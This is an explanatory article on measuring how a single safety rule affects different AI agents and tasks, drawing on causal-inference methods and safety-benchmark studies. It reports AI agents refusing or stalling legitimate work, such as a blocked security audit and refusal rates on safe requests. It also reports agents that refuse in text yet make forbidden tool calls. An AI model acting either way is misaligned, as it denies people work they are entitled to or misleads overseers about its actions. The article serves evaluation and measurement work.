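# Measuring how one safety rule affects different AI agents and tasks

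## What it means for one rule to affect agents differently

Companies that run AI agents often set rules that apply to all of them, such as a sentence in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before any user's request) or a stricter setting on a classifier that screens requests. The same rule can reduce unsafe behaviour in one agent, have little effect on a second and stop a third from doing legitimate work. Statisticians call this effect heterogeneity. Medical researchers and economists have studied it for decades, and many of their methods also apply to AI agents.

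Suppose an operator gives every agent it runs the same instruction, "If you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse it." This could benefit people whom a dangerous answer would have hurt, as well as the operator, which is responsible for what its agents do, but it could disadvantage people whose legitimate requests look dangerous.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested how the wording of safety priorities affects 13 language models. The study kept the users' requests the same and varied the system prompt, stating each of eight priorities vaguely, then with explicit conditions, then with a default action for uncertain cases, such as refusing. Twelve of the 13 models were more inclined to refuse under the third wording than under the first, while the average ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones barely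 changed. By the paper's formulas, a model with the average scores would refuse about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones under the vague wording, and about 80% and 5.8% when the prompt includes a default action. The choice of priority had a small effect on the ability to tell the two apart, and the direction of that effect varied between models. The tests used single benchmark requests rather than long agent tasks, and the samples for the three proprietary models contained only 28 to 30 requests, so the figures are better evidence of the overall pattern than of how any one product behaves.

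Losses are easiest to find in security work, because checking a system for holes looks much like preparing to break into it. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a product engineer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for simple vulnerabilities in the engineer's own project. The agent found one that took a single line to fix. Then the safeguards against cyber misuse stopped the work, although Anthropic's usage policy does not prohibit security research on one's own systems, and the engineer finished the job with an open-weight model. Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026) similarly argues that the restrictions slow teams responding to live attacks, while attackers work without them. One anecdote and one argument from a security company cannot establish how common such blocks are, but they suggest counting defensive security tasks separately.

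### The result with the rule and the result without it

An agent is an AI model together with its prompt, its tools and the software around it. A task is a piece of work, such as fixing a bug or checking a login page for flaws. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. An arm is one of the conditions being compared, which here are with the rule and without it. Let Y = 1 if the result of a run is acceptable and Y = 0 if it is not. A result is acceptable if the agent does a legitimate task properly or declines an unsafe request.

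Every run then has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result with the rule in force, and Y(0) is the result without it. Suppose an agent would deliver a sound report on its owner's login page without the rule and would refuse the job with it. Then Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. The individual effect of the rule is the difference:

Y(1) − Y(0)

In this case it is −1. It is +1 where the rule turns a bad result into an acceptable one, and 0 where the result is the same either way. The operator sees only one of the two outcomes. Let Z = 1 for a run with the rule and Z = 0 for a run without it. In the notation of *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026), the observed result is

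Y = Z·Y(1) + (1 − Z)·Y(0)

and the other outcome is missing.

The idea comes from agricultural experiments. Jerzy Neyman introduced the notation in his 1923 thesis, and Imbens recounts in *Instrumental Variables* (2014) that both Neyman and Ronald Fisher had plots of land in mind as the units. A plot has one yield under fertiliser A and another under fertiliser B, but the farmer can apply only one of them.

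For half a century, researchers used potential-outcomes notation only for randomised experiments. Donald Rubin extended it to observational studies in 1974, and Paul Holland named the framework the Rubin Causal Model in 1986. *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (Li and Mealli, 2014) records Rubin's account of a lunch with Neyman in the 1970s. Rubin proposed treating all causal questions as questions about missing potential outcomes. Neyman didn't mention that the idea was his own. He replied that causality was "far too speculative in nonrandomized settings" and changed the subject. Rubin learned what was in Neyman's thesis only when an English translation appeared in 1990.

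### Average, group and conditional effects

The average effect is the mean of the individual effects over a stated mix of agents and tasks. With E for the mean,

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The right-hand side makes measurement possible because it is a difference between two averages, neither of which requires knowing both outcomes of the same run.

The group effect restricts the mean to a named group g, such as security audits, or all agents built on one model:

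E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G = g]

The conditional effect is the mean among cases that share a set of measured features x, for instance small models with web access working on Python code:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

A group effect is therefore a conditional effect with a single, coarse feature.

The features must be fixed before the rule can act. An analyst who drops every refusal and compares the arms on the remaining runs has discarded the runs that the rule changed. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which comparing only runs with the same result Y gives a difference of zero between the arms, whatever the treatment did. Dropping runs whose results are missing, perhaps because they crashed or timed out, can cause a milder form of the same error.

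*Decoding ML Decision* (Yun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20 randomised experiments at Meta with half a billion users each. It defines separate effects for the whole population, a segment of users and a single user, and forms the segments by dividing a user feature into equal-sized bins. The single-user effect is a person's outcome with the change minus the same person's outcome without it. Nobody can calculate this, because each user is in only one arm of an experiment.

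### What random assignment reveals

If each team decides whether to switch the rule on, teams with easy work may do so first, and their agents would then outperform the rest even if the rule did nothing. Random assignment removes this bias. If a coin toss decides whether each run has the rule, the runs with it are a fair sample of all runs, so their mean result estimates E[Y(1)]. The mean result of the runs without the rule estimates E[Y(0)], and the difference between the two means estimates the average effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) notes that Neyman's 1923 work already included an unbiased estimator of this effect. The same reasoning holds inside any group whose membership does not depend on the toss, so a randomised test can also estimate group and conditional effects.

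Without a coin toss to assign the rule, or further assumptions, an operator cannot tell from its logs alone whether the rule helps or hurts. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, works out what an analyst can learn when nobody knows why some units got a treatment and others did not. When the outcome is a success rate and there are two arms, the average effect could lie anywhere in a range 100 percentage points wide, and that range always includes zero.

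The method requires that the rule be the same in every run and that the result of one run not depend on which arm another run is in. The first condition fails if someone updates the classifier halfway through the test. The second can fail when agents share files or pass work to each other, because the rule in one run can then affect the result of another.

Even a perfect experiment cannot show how a rule affects individual runs. It shows how often runs succeed in each arm, but not which successes in one arm would have been failures in the other. Suppose success rises from 80% to 85%. The rule might have turned 5 failures in every 100 runs into successes and done no damage, or it might have turned 15 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. Both possibilities produce the same two percentages, so a larger sample cannot distinguish them. In the terms of *Heterogeneous Treatment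 Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022), the researcher learns the distribution of outcomes in each arm and nothing else about their joint distribution. The method in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) recovers the joint distribution, but only with two assumptions beyond randomisation.

An operator can test the same AI agent on the same task with and without the rule, a comparison that patients and farm plots do not allow. But two runs can end differently even under the same prompt, so a single pair of runs is not enough to determine the rule's effect.

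### A good average with a bad group inside it

An invented example shows how much an average can hide. An operator has 1,000 legitimate tasks, of which 900 are routine and 100 are security audits that customers have ordered on their own systems. The percentages in this example are true rates, free of sampling noise.

| Tasks | Number | Acceptable without the rule | Acceptable with the rule | Effect |
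|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 720 (80%) | 765 (85%) | +5 points |
| Security audits | 100 | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) | −30 points |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 815 (81.5%) | +1.5 points |

The average effect is the sum of the group effects, each multiplied by the group's share of the tasks:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−30) = 4.5 − 3 = +1.5 percentage points

With the rule, 45 more routine tasks and 30 fewer audits end acceptably. An operator who looks only at the bottom row sees a modest improvement, but for a customer who buys only audits, the failure rate rises from 20% to 50%. No one could have predicted this difference from the starting rates, which were 80% for both groups. The overall gain of 1.5 percentage points also depends on the mix of tasks. A larger share of audits would lower it even if the rule's effect on each group stayed the same.

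A careless comparison would make the rule look even better. If the operator had turned the rule on only for routine tasks and compared them with audits under the old prompt, it would have found 85% against 80% and might have reported a 5-point gain for the whole service.

Researchers who run clinical and economic trials know this problem well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials of people working with and without AI, warns that "Mean effects can mask harm to subgroups". The same arithmetic applies when the units are agents and tasks rather than people.

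Several changes may overlap, which makes it harder to see which group a rule has hurt. In April 2026 Anthropic added a system-prompt instruction to make Claude Code less wordy, then withdrew it four days later because, in combination with other prompt changes, it hurt coding quality. The instruction had nothing to do with safety, but it was one sentence applied across several models, and the problem was slow to diagnose. It was the last of three changes, each of which affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Together they looked like a broad and erratic decline, and Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems users had reported.

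### Three separate questions

People who worry about uneven effects may be asking whether the effects differ at all, for whom they differ, or whether anyone ends up worse off. An operator can have a clear answer to one of these questions without being able to answer the others.

An average effect does not show whether a rule affects agents or tasks differently, because that depends on how much the individual effects vary. Fisher and Neyman disagreed over a version of this point in the 1930s. Fisher's hypothesis was that a treatment has no effect on any unit, while Neyman tested the more general hypothesis that the effects average to zero. *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (2014) compares the two. They are equivalent if the treatment has the same effect on every unit, but not if the effects vary. For example, a rule that adds 5 points on half of all tasks and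 subtracts 5 points on the other half satisfies Neyman's hypothesis but violates Fisher's.

To find out where a rule's effects differ, the operator needs a feature it can observe before a run, such as the type of task or the underlying model, and the conditional effect has to vary with that feature. The records may not contain one. A rule could help some audits and ruin others for reasons nobody logged, and the operator would then know that the effects vary but not which runs to exempt.

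A rule harms a group if its effect on that group is below zero, regardless of its effect on other groups. For example, a different rule might require agents to confirm who owns a system before they start work on it. If acceptable results rose from 80% to 81% on routine tasks and from 50% to 90% on audits, the group effects would be 39 points apart. That is wider than the 35-point gap in the table above, but the rule may not have made any task worse. A third rule that lowered every group's rate by 2 points would affect all groups equally and harm each of them.

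"Worse off" can also describe a group or a single case. A group is worse off when its group effect is negative, which a randomised test can establish. A single case is worse off when its own Y(1) − Y(0) equals −1. Some such cases must exist if the group effect is negative, but they can also exist if it is positive. The rule may have caused some of the 900 routine tasks to fail even though the group gained 5 points, and the experiment can put limits on the number of such failures but cannot determine it exactly.

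## Choosing the outcomes, the weights and the scale

The example of 900 routine tasks and 100 security audits depends on three choices: the outcome (whether a run ended acceptably), the weights (each group's share of the tasks) and the scale (percentage points). An analyst makes these choices before estimating anything, and each can create or hide a difference between groups even when the agents' behavior doesn't change.

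### What counts as a good result

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested one safety rule on agents built from GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rule was a paragraph at the end of the system prompt that told the agent to check its authority before making any tool call (a command to outside software, such as a database query), to leave sensitive personal data alone without explicit permission, and to explain why it could not comply if a request seemed to break privacy rules. The agents worked as assistants in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, human resources, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had seven adversarial requests and two legitimate ones, each written in two wordings. Every request ran with a neutral prompt, with the safety paragraph, and with a different paragraph that encouraged tool use. Each of these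 versions ran with no outside control, with a control that logged forbidden calls, and with one that blocked them. Each combination ran three times, and this GAP benchmark produced 17,420 usable runs in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the results are more useful for learning how to measure a rule's effect than for judging current products.

The main outcome was whether the agent attempted a forbidden tool call. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its text but made a forbidden call anyway in 21% of adversarial runs. Checking only whether the agent's answer refused the request would have been simpler, but it would have missed these calls.

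Even among harmful actions, the choice of outcome can decide whether a safety measure seems to work. Blocking forbidden calls did not detectably change how often any model attempted one, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points. But it reduced the share of runs in which an attempt ended with personal data in the answer, by 6 points for Claude and 31 for GLM under the neutral prompt. An analyst who counted only attempts would miss this reduction, which was about five times as large for GLM as for Claude.

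Neither outcome measures whether agents completed legitimate work. The benchmark includes 12 legitimate tasks, which account for 3,887 of the runs, but Cartagena and Teixeira scored them only for forbidden calls. They found such calls in 1.8% of these runs under the neutral prompt and 1.9% with the safety paragraph. An agent that refused all 12 tasks would have received the best possible score, 0%, so the study can't show whether the paragraph stopped any legitimate work.

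An operator needs to know how a safety rule affects refusals of both unsafe and safe requests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports both for one safety prompt, tested on 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that look unsafe. The prompt raised one model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, and its refusals of safe requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. This is a gain of 19.5 points on the unsafe requests alone, but only 2.7 points over all 450 requests, of which the model handled 335 correctly without the prompt and 347 with it. Counting both kinds of request also helps to separate better judgement from a general reluctance to answer. Gupta and Tanwisuth measure the first as discriminability and the second as refusal criterion.

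The loss of legitimate work can differ greatly between agents. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often models refused ordinary agent tasks after seeing examples of refusals. With 20 examples, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0% to 0.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Gemma4-4B had the highest final rate, 20.8%, but it had refused 15.7% of the tasks without any examples. Ranking the models by final rate would wrongly attribute those existing refusals to the examples.

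Refusals are also only part of the loss. *SkillShield* (2026) tested security prompts on 731 harmless coding tasks and counted refusals on safety grounds. The type of prompt with the most refusals had an average refusal rate of 1.49%, although one model refused 16.3% of tasks under one set of rules. The test used single responses and did not check whether the agent finished the job, so these figures would miss an agent that accepted a task and then did it badly. Refusal counts can also overstate the loss. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that standard evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal, although a user who answers it may still get the work done.

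The definition of lost work can greatly change the total. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compared ways of filtering 1,250 chat exchanges that people had labelled by hand. A filter on users' messages reduced the share of exchanges that ended with a useful answer from 94.00% to 47.84%, a loss of 577 useful answers. Only 41 of the blocked exchanges began with a safe request. Most of the others began with harmful requests that the model would have handled safely without the filter, for instance by declining with an explanation, which the study counts as a useful answer. An operator that cares only about legitimate requests would therefore report 41 losses instead of 577.

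Somebody also has to label the runs, and many studies give that job to another AI model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 wordings of the judge's instructions and found that DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Using the same wording in both arms helps but does not remove the problem. Suppose the judge flags a share s of real violations and a share f of harmless runs. If the true violation rate is p0 without the rule and p1 with it, the measured effect is

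(s − f) × (p1 − p0)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true fall of 20 points looks like a fall of 16. If the judge is less accurate on another agent's style, so that s = 0.7 and f = 0.2, the same true fall looks like 10 points. The two agents would seem to respond differently even though only the judge's accuracy differed. Analysts can guard against this by checking the judge against human labels separately for each agent, and by using fixed rules where possible. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over many steps, has one judge for unsafe actions and another for over-refusal. It uses the over-refusal judge only when fixed checks of policy and authorisation cannot determine whether a refusal was correct.

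### Which mix of tasks the average describes

In the invented example, audits were 10% of tasks and the average effect was +1.5 points. If audits are 20% of tasks, it becomes

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−30) = 4 − 6 = −2 percentage points

The average is zero when one task in seven is an audit, so two operators could test the same rule on the same agents and reach opposite verdicts if audits are more than a seventh of one operator's tasks and less than a seventh of the other's.

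The mix of tasks in a benchmark usually reflects what is easy to test. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks to US occupations. Most of the tasks are programming, from a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the examples they analysed and legal work 0.3%. If a rule made every legal task fail and changed nothing else, an average over those examples would fall by only 0.3 points.

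Employment is the wrong target for most operators, though, because agents' work is not yet spread across fields in the way people's work is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found that nearly half were for software engineering, while no other field accounted for more than a few percent. For an operator with similar customers, a benchmark heavy in programming may be less distorted than a comparison with the labour market suggests, but the operator's own logs are the best guide to how tasks should be weighted.

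Even with logs, an evaluator must choose which unit to count. Suppose a coding job takes 50 tool calls and an email job takes 2, and customers order equal numbers of each. Coding is then 50% of jobs but 96% of tool calls. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents long workflows for this reason. An operator reporting how often a rule triggers must also choose whether to count per request, per session or per user.

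Frequency may also be a poor measure of importance. In the same data, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If a rule raised the error rate on those actions by 10 percentage points, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.08 points, which would be easy to miss. An operator that cares more about irreversible errors can give them more weight, but it should also publish the unweighted result so that readers can see how much difference the weights made.

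The mix of safe and unsafe requests usually matters most. In the test set that *PsychoSafe* used, 44% of requests are unsafe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues for adjusting benchmark rates to how common each kind of request is in practice, and uses a figure of about 1% for attempts to get round a model's safeguards in a collection of real chats. Applied to the *PsychoSafe* result, that share gives

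0.01 × 19.5 − 0.99 × 10.8 ≈ −10.5 percentage points

If 1% of requests were unsafe, the prompt that gained 2.7 points on the test set would lose 10.5. It would break even only if about 36% were unsafe. These figures give a prevented violation and a refused legitimate request equal weight, which few operators would accept. At the 1% share, the prompt is worthwhile if preventing one violation outweighs refusing about 55 legitimate requests. That threshold is too high, because the safe requests in the test were written to look dangerous and ordinary requests would probably trigger far fewer refusals.

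Hu and colleagues used both a benchmark and real traffic to measure what happened when a system that already filtered the model's responses also filtered users' messages. On the benchmark, which contains far more harmful material than normal traffic, the share of blocked exchanges rose from 9.60% to 52.08%. On 150,454 real messages from two days of use, it rose from 0.1143% to 0.1489%, or about 52 more blocks. An operator that planned for the benchmark's 42-point rise would have overestimated the real increase by a factor of more than a thousand.

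Reweighting group effects corrects the mix only if the rule has the same effect within each group on the benchmark as in real use. That assumption is doubtful for harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the wording of two public sets of harmful prompts with ordinary chat messages. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the chat messages. Some of that gap is expected because ordinary messages are mostly harmless, and the comparison does not measure how far the benchmarks differ from real misuse. The gap is still a reason to distrust an adjustment that changes only the weights.

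Replaying real requests avoids part of the problem because the examples already occur in their natural proportions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave after release. OpenAI reports that, for one model, the replay predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The data left out business accounts, direct access by developers and OpenAI's coding agent, so an operator of agents could not use the same weights.

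### Percentage points, log-odds and ceilings

The GAP benchmark shows how the ranking of the same agents can change with the scale. A run counts as safe here if the agent attempted no forbidden tool call. Each rate is based on about 750 runs, all with adversarial requests.

| Model | Safe, neutral prompt | Safe, with safety paragraph | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Fall in unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
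| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 42 | 1.79 | 61% |
| GLM | 23% | 60% | 37 | 1.61 | 48% |
| Kimi | 30% | 64% | 34 | 1.42 | 49% |
| Grok | 33% | 57% | 24 | 0.99 | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 21% | 38% | 17 | 0.84 | 22% |
| Claude | 80% | 95% | 15 | 1.56 | 75% |

The odds of a safe run are p/(1 − p), where p is the share of safe runs. Claude's odds went from 80/20 = 4 to 95/5 = 19. The gain in log-odds is the natural logarithm of the second figure divided by the first:

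ln(19/4) = ln(4.75) ≈ 1.56

The last column compares the unsafe rates, so Claude's fall from 20% to 5% is a reduction of 75%.

Claude's rank depends on the scale. It gained the least in percentage points, ranked third in log-odds and had the largest proportional fall in unsafe runs. But DeepSeek responded less than GPT-5.2, GLM, Kimi and Grok on every scale.

Claude gained the fewest points partly because of a ceiling effect. It started at 80%, so it could gain at most 20 points. In human resources, Claude was safe in 98% of runs without the paragraph and 100% with it, while in computer infrastructure it went from 49% to 75%. These gains of 2 and 26 points don't show that the paragraph works better on infrastructure tasks, because 2 points was the most Claude could gain in human resources.

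Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, which reduces the ceiling effect but makes small errors matter more. A rise from 98% to 99% is about as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 67%. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's rate with the safety paragraph runs from 93% to 97%. If its starting rate was exactly 80%, it gained between 13 and 17 points, or between 1.20 and 2.09 in log-odds. The log-odds range would put it anywhere from fourth to first among the six, so the data do not firmly establish its third place. At 100%, the log-odds are infinite, so analysts have to add a small correction to the counts before calculating a gain.

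An interaction is a difference between the effects in two groups, so it too depends on the scale. Suppose a rule multiplies every agent's odds of a safe run by 4.5. An agent that starts at 80% rises to 94.7%, and one that starts at 30% rises to 65.9%. The effects are equal in log-odds, so there is no interaction on that scale, but the gains of 14.7 and 35.9 percentage points differ by about 21 points. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) defines the absence of interaction separately for differences, ratios and odds ratios, and notes that an effect can be uniform on one scale and vary on another. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) gives the example of a treatment whose absolute effect is constant but whose relative effect varies.

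Medical researchers have not settled on one scale. Andersen (2021), in *Absolute vs. relative effects*, warns that conclusions about subgroups depend on the scale whenever a treatment works and the subgroups start from different rates. The warning holds in most cases, but there are exceptions. For example, a rise from 30% to 50% equals a rise from 50% to 70% in both percentage points and log-odds. Among 28 recent trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with a yes-or-no main outcome, Andersen found that 17 compared subgroups on a relative scale, 9 on an absolute scale and only one on both.

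Some statisticians argue that one scale is naturally more stable. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* gives theoretical reasons to think that absolute differences vary more between groups than ratios or odds ratios do. If so, an effect in log-odds would predict the effect on an untested agent better than an absolute difference would. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, replies that these arguments depend on describing each group by its starting rate, which is easy to interpret but only one possible choice. Wang seems right that mathematics alone cannot pick the scale, so whether log-odds predict better for AI agents has to be tested with data.

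The decision to be made is a more reliable guide to choosing a scale. An operator that wants to know how many violations a rule will prevent, or how many legitimate jobs it will stop, needs the effect in percentage points, because multiplying that by the number of runs gives a count. *Quantification of Treatment Effect Modification on Both an Additive and Multiplicative Scale* makes this case for medicine, where the aim is to prevent as many deaths as possible. If two agents handle equal numbers of similar requests, adding the paragraph to GPT-5.2 prevents almost three times as many unsafe runs as adding it to Claude. Log-odds are more useful for judging whether an agent's response is unusual given its starting rate. The proportional fall in unsafe runs is useful to a customer who has already chosen an agent and wants to know how much of the remaining danger the rule removes.

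A rule can also do more harm than good where the starting risk is low. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* recommends reporting absolute and relative effects at different levels of starting risk, partly because even a small treatment harm can outweigh the benefit for patients at low risk. Suppose a rule halves violations everywhere but also ruins one legitimate job in every 100 runs. If 20% of runs would be violations without the rule, it prevents 10 violations for each job it ruins. If only 1% would be, it prevents one violation for every two jobs it ruins. The relative effect is the same in both groups, so reporting it alone would hide this difference.

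### Runs that the rule itself removes

The third prompt in the GAP benchmark told agents to call tools proactively and use all of them. Five models became less safe, as one would expect, but DeepSeek's safe rate rose from 21% to 50%.

The likely explanation is that DeepSeek made fewer tool calls of every kind. Its average fell from 3.4 calls per run to 1.8, and the share of runs with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%. A run without a tool call cannot contain a forbidden one, so it automatically counts as safe. Cartagena and Teixeira do not know why a prompt that encouraged tool use had this effect on one model.

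The runs with at least one call are not comparable between the two prompts, even though the experiment applied both prompts to the same requests, because the prompt changed which runs had a call. Such runs made up 93% of one arm and 65% of the other. Among them, DeepSeek's safe rate was 14% under the neutral prompt and 22% with encouragement, so excluding the runs without calls shrinks the reversal to 8 points.

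Measuring safety only among runs that make a tool call can make a helpful rule look harmful. In an invented example, 100 runs without the rule include 20 with no tool call, 20 with only permitted calls and 60 with a forbidden call. With the rule, 15 of the permitted runs and 30 of the forbidden runs make no call instead, and the other runs do not change. The share of runs without a forbidden call rises from 40% to 70%. Among runs with at least one call, that share falls from 20 in 80 (25%) to 5 in 35 (14%). An analyst who looked only at those runs would report that the rule made the agent more dangerous, although no run became less safe.

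This is an old error in medicine. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* describes a hypothetical treatment that prevents some cases of kidney failure but doesn't affect anyone's risk of a heart attack. Among patients who develop kidney failure, the heart attack rates in the two arms still differ by 6 percentage points, because the treatment changed who developed kidney failure. *A First Course in Causal Inference* states that comparing arms among cases with the same value of a variable measured after treatment has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged.

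The same problem affects comparisons between models. Under the neutral prompt, each of the six models was safe in only 11% to 24% of the runs in which it made a tool call, and Cartagena and Teixeira take this as a sign that the models' safety reasoning is similarly limited. However, Claude made a call in about a quarter of its runs and DeepSeek in more than nine-tenths. If Claude declined the most obviously improper requests and DeepSeek attempted them, the two percentages are based on different sets of requests.

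A sound way to study tool avoidance is to treat it as an outcome and keep every run in the denominator. With the safety paragraph, the share of GPT-5.2's runs that made no tool call rose from 22% to 67%, while the share that made calls and stayed safe fell from about 9% to about 5%. The 42-point gain in its safe rate therefore came entirely from runs with no tool call. The other models followed much the same pattern. In five of the six, the share of runs without a call rose by more than the safe rate did. The exception was DeepSeek, where the share without a call rose 16 points and the safe rate rose 17. On adversarial requests, an agent that makes no tool call is doing what the operator wants. On a legitimate request that needs a tool, avoiding tools would leave the work undone, but the benchmark did not score whether agents completed its legitimate tasks.

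Filters cause a similar problem when analysts divide the number of harmful responses by the number of responses that users saw. In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, the filter on users' messages reduced harmful responses from 46 to 16, a fall of 65%. The harmful share of the responses shown fell by only 31%, from 3.68% to 2.55%, because the filter also removed hundreds of harmless responses. Hu and colleagues base their main safety measure on all incoming messages, since blocking more traffic can by itself change the harmful share of the responses shown.

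Run length, the number of tool calls and the agent's own statement of how risky a task seemed are also unsuitable for defining groups, because the rule may change them. Measuring a feature before the rule is applied avoids this problem. However, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, show that asking people about a trait before a treatment may change how they respond to the treatment. An AI agent could react in the same way if the question about risk stayed in its context. Unlike survey researchers, operators can easily avoid this by classifying the request from its text or by asking the question in a separate run that the tested agent never sees.

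## Designing the test: agents, tasks and repeated runs

An operator that has chosen its outcome, weights and scale still has to decide which runs to collect. If it tried the rule on one agent with coding tasks and on another with legal tasks, it could not tell whether a difference in effect came from the agents or from the tasks. A crossed design avoids this problem because every agent attempts every task with and without the rule.

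### Every agent on every task

Suppose the operator has 12 agents and 200 tasks. It makes two copies of each agent, with the same model, tools and settings, and adds the rule to one of them. Both copies attempt every task five times, which makes 12 × 200 × 2 × 5 = 24,000 runs. Each run starts from a clean copy of the files and accounts it needs, so nothing left over from one run can affect another. The operator mixes runs with and without the rule in random order. If it finished one group before starting the other, any change caused by a model update in between would look like an effect of the rule.

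A cell is one agent paired with one task. The rule is the only planned difference between the arms within a cell, so subtracting one arm's success rate from the other's cancels out the difficulty of the task and the skill of the agent.

Crossing also shows when the effect of one factor depends on another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) varied five parts of a coding agent's configuration, including the time limit, the underlying model and how much the agent knew about the task. It tested all 432 combinations five times on each of four scientific tasks. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Varying only the time limit could have shown either that extra time helps or that it doesn't, depending on the model and instructions used.

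The test should use several wordings of the rule, because models can react to a quirk of phrasing. In the example, each of the 2,400 cells has five runs with the rule, so the operator can write five paraphrases and use each once per cell, without adding runs. If the effects of possible paraphrases have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a test of a single paraphrase estimates the rule's general effect with a standard error of at least 5 points, however many runs it includes. Using five paraphrases reduces this part of the error to 5/√5 ≈ 2.2 points. An operator that will never change the rule's wording can test that wording alone, but the result may not hold for a reworded version.

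Paraphrases of the rule have to keep its meaning. "Refuse if you are unsure" and "decline when in doubt" are two wordings of one rule, while "be careful" is a weaker rule. Gupta and Tanwisuth's three wordings differed in meaning, since only the last one told the model what to do by default. The operator can also add a harmless sentence of similar length to the prompts without the rule, in case any added text changes how an agent behaves.

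### A model of the results

Let i stand for the agent, j for the task and k for the wording, and let Z = 1 with the rule and 0 without it. The chance that a run ends acceptably, in percentage points, is

μ + α_i + β_j + γ_ij + Z × (τ + u_i + v_j + w_ij + q_k + s_ik)

The terms before the bracket describe the agents without the rule. μ is the overall success rate, α_i is how much better or worse agent i is than the others, β_j is how easy task j is, and γ_ij accounts for agent i being unusually good or bad at task j.

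The bracket holds the effect of the rule. The average effect is τ, and the other terms are departures from it:

- u_i is the interaction between rule and agent. If it varies a lot, the operator may need different rules for different agents.
- v_j is the interaction between rule and task. A large negative value for security audits would mean that the rule hurts audits whichever agent does them.
- w_ij is what remains when a particular agent responds unusually on a particular task. If this term is large, an exemption for one agent or one type of task will miss much of the harm.
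- q_k is the effect of the wording, and s_ik allows one agent to react to a wording more strongly than another does.

For example, with τ = 2, u_i = 3, v_j = −25, w_ij = −6, q_k = 1 and s_ik = 0, the rule lowers that agent's success on that task by 25 points. The rule helps on average and this agent responds better than most, but the task's negative effect is larger than those two benefits combined.

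Analysts can write the same terms in log-odds, which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. A mixed model treats the agents and tasks as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each set of terms varies. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends such models because, unlike a simple average, they also estimate how difficult each test question is and how much of the variation comes from each source.

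### Noise in a single cell

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next with the same setup. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in commercial web software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Wiedmann and colleagues found that in 42% of their configurations, only some of the five runs finished.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this noise with 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks. They used three models, two sets of surrounding software and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They ran the whole benchmark ten times under each combination, and the gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at a temperature of 0, which should in theory make a model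 produce the same output every time. This was partly because of rounding and the way servers process requests together. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

The results also show how many tasks an agent solves only some of the time. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. On the difference, 37.4% of tasks, it would succeed on some attempts and fail on others.

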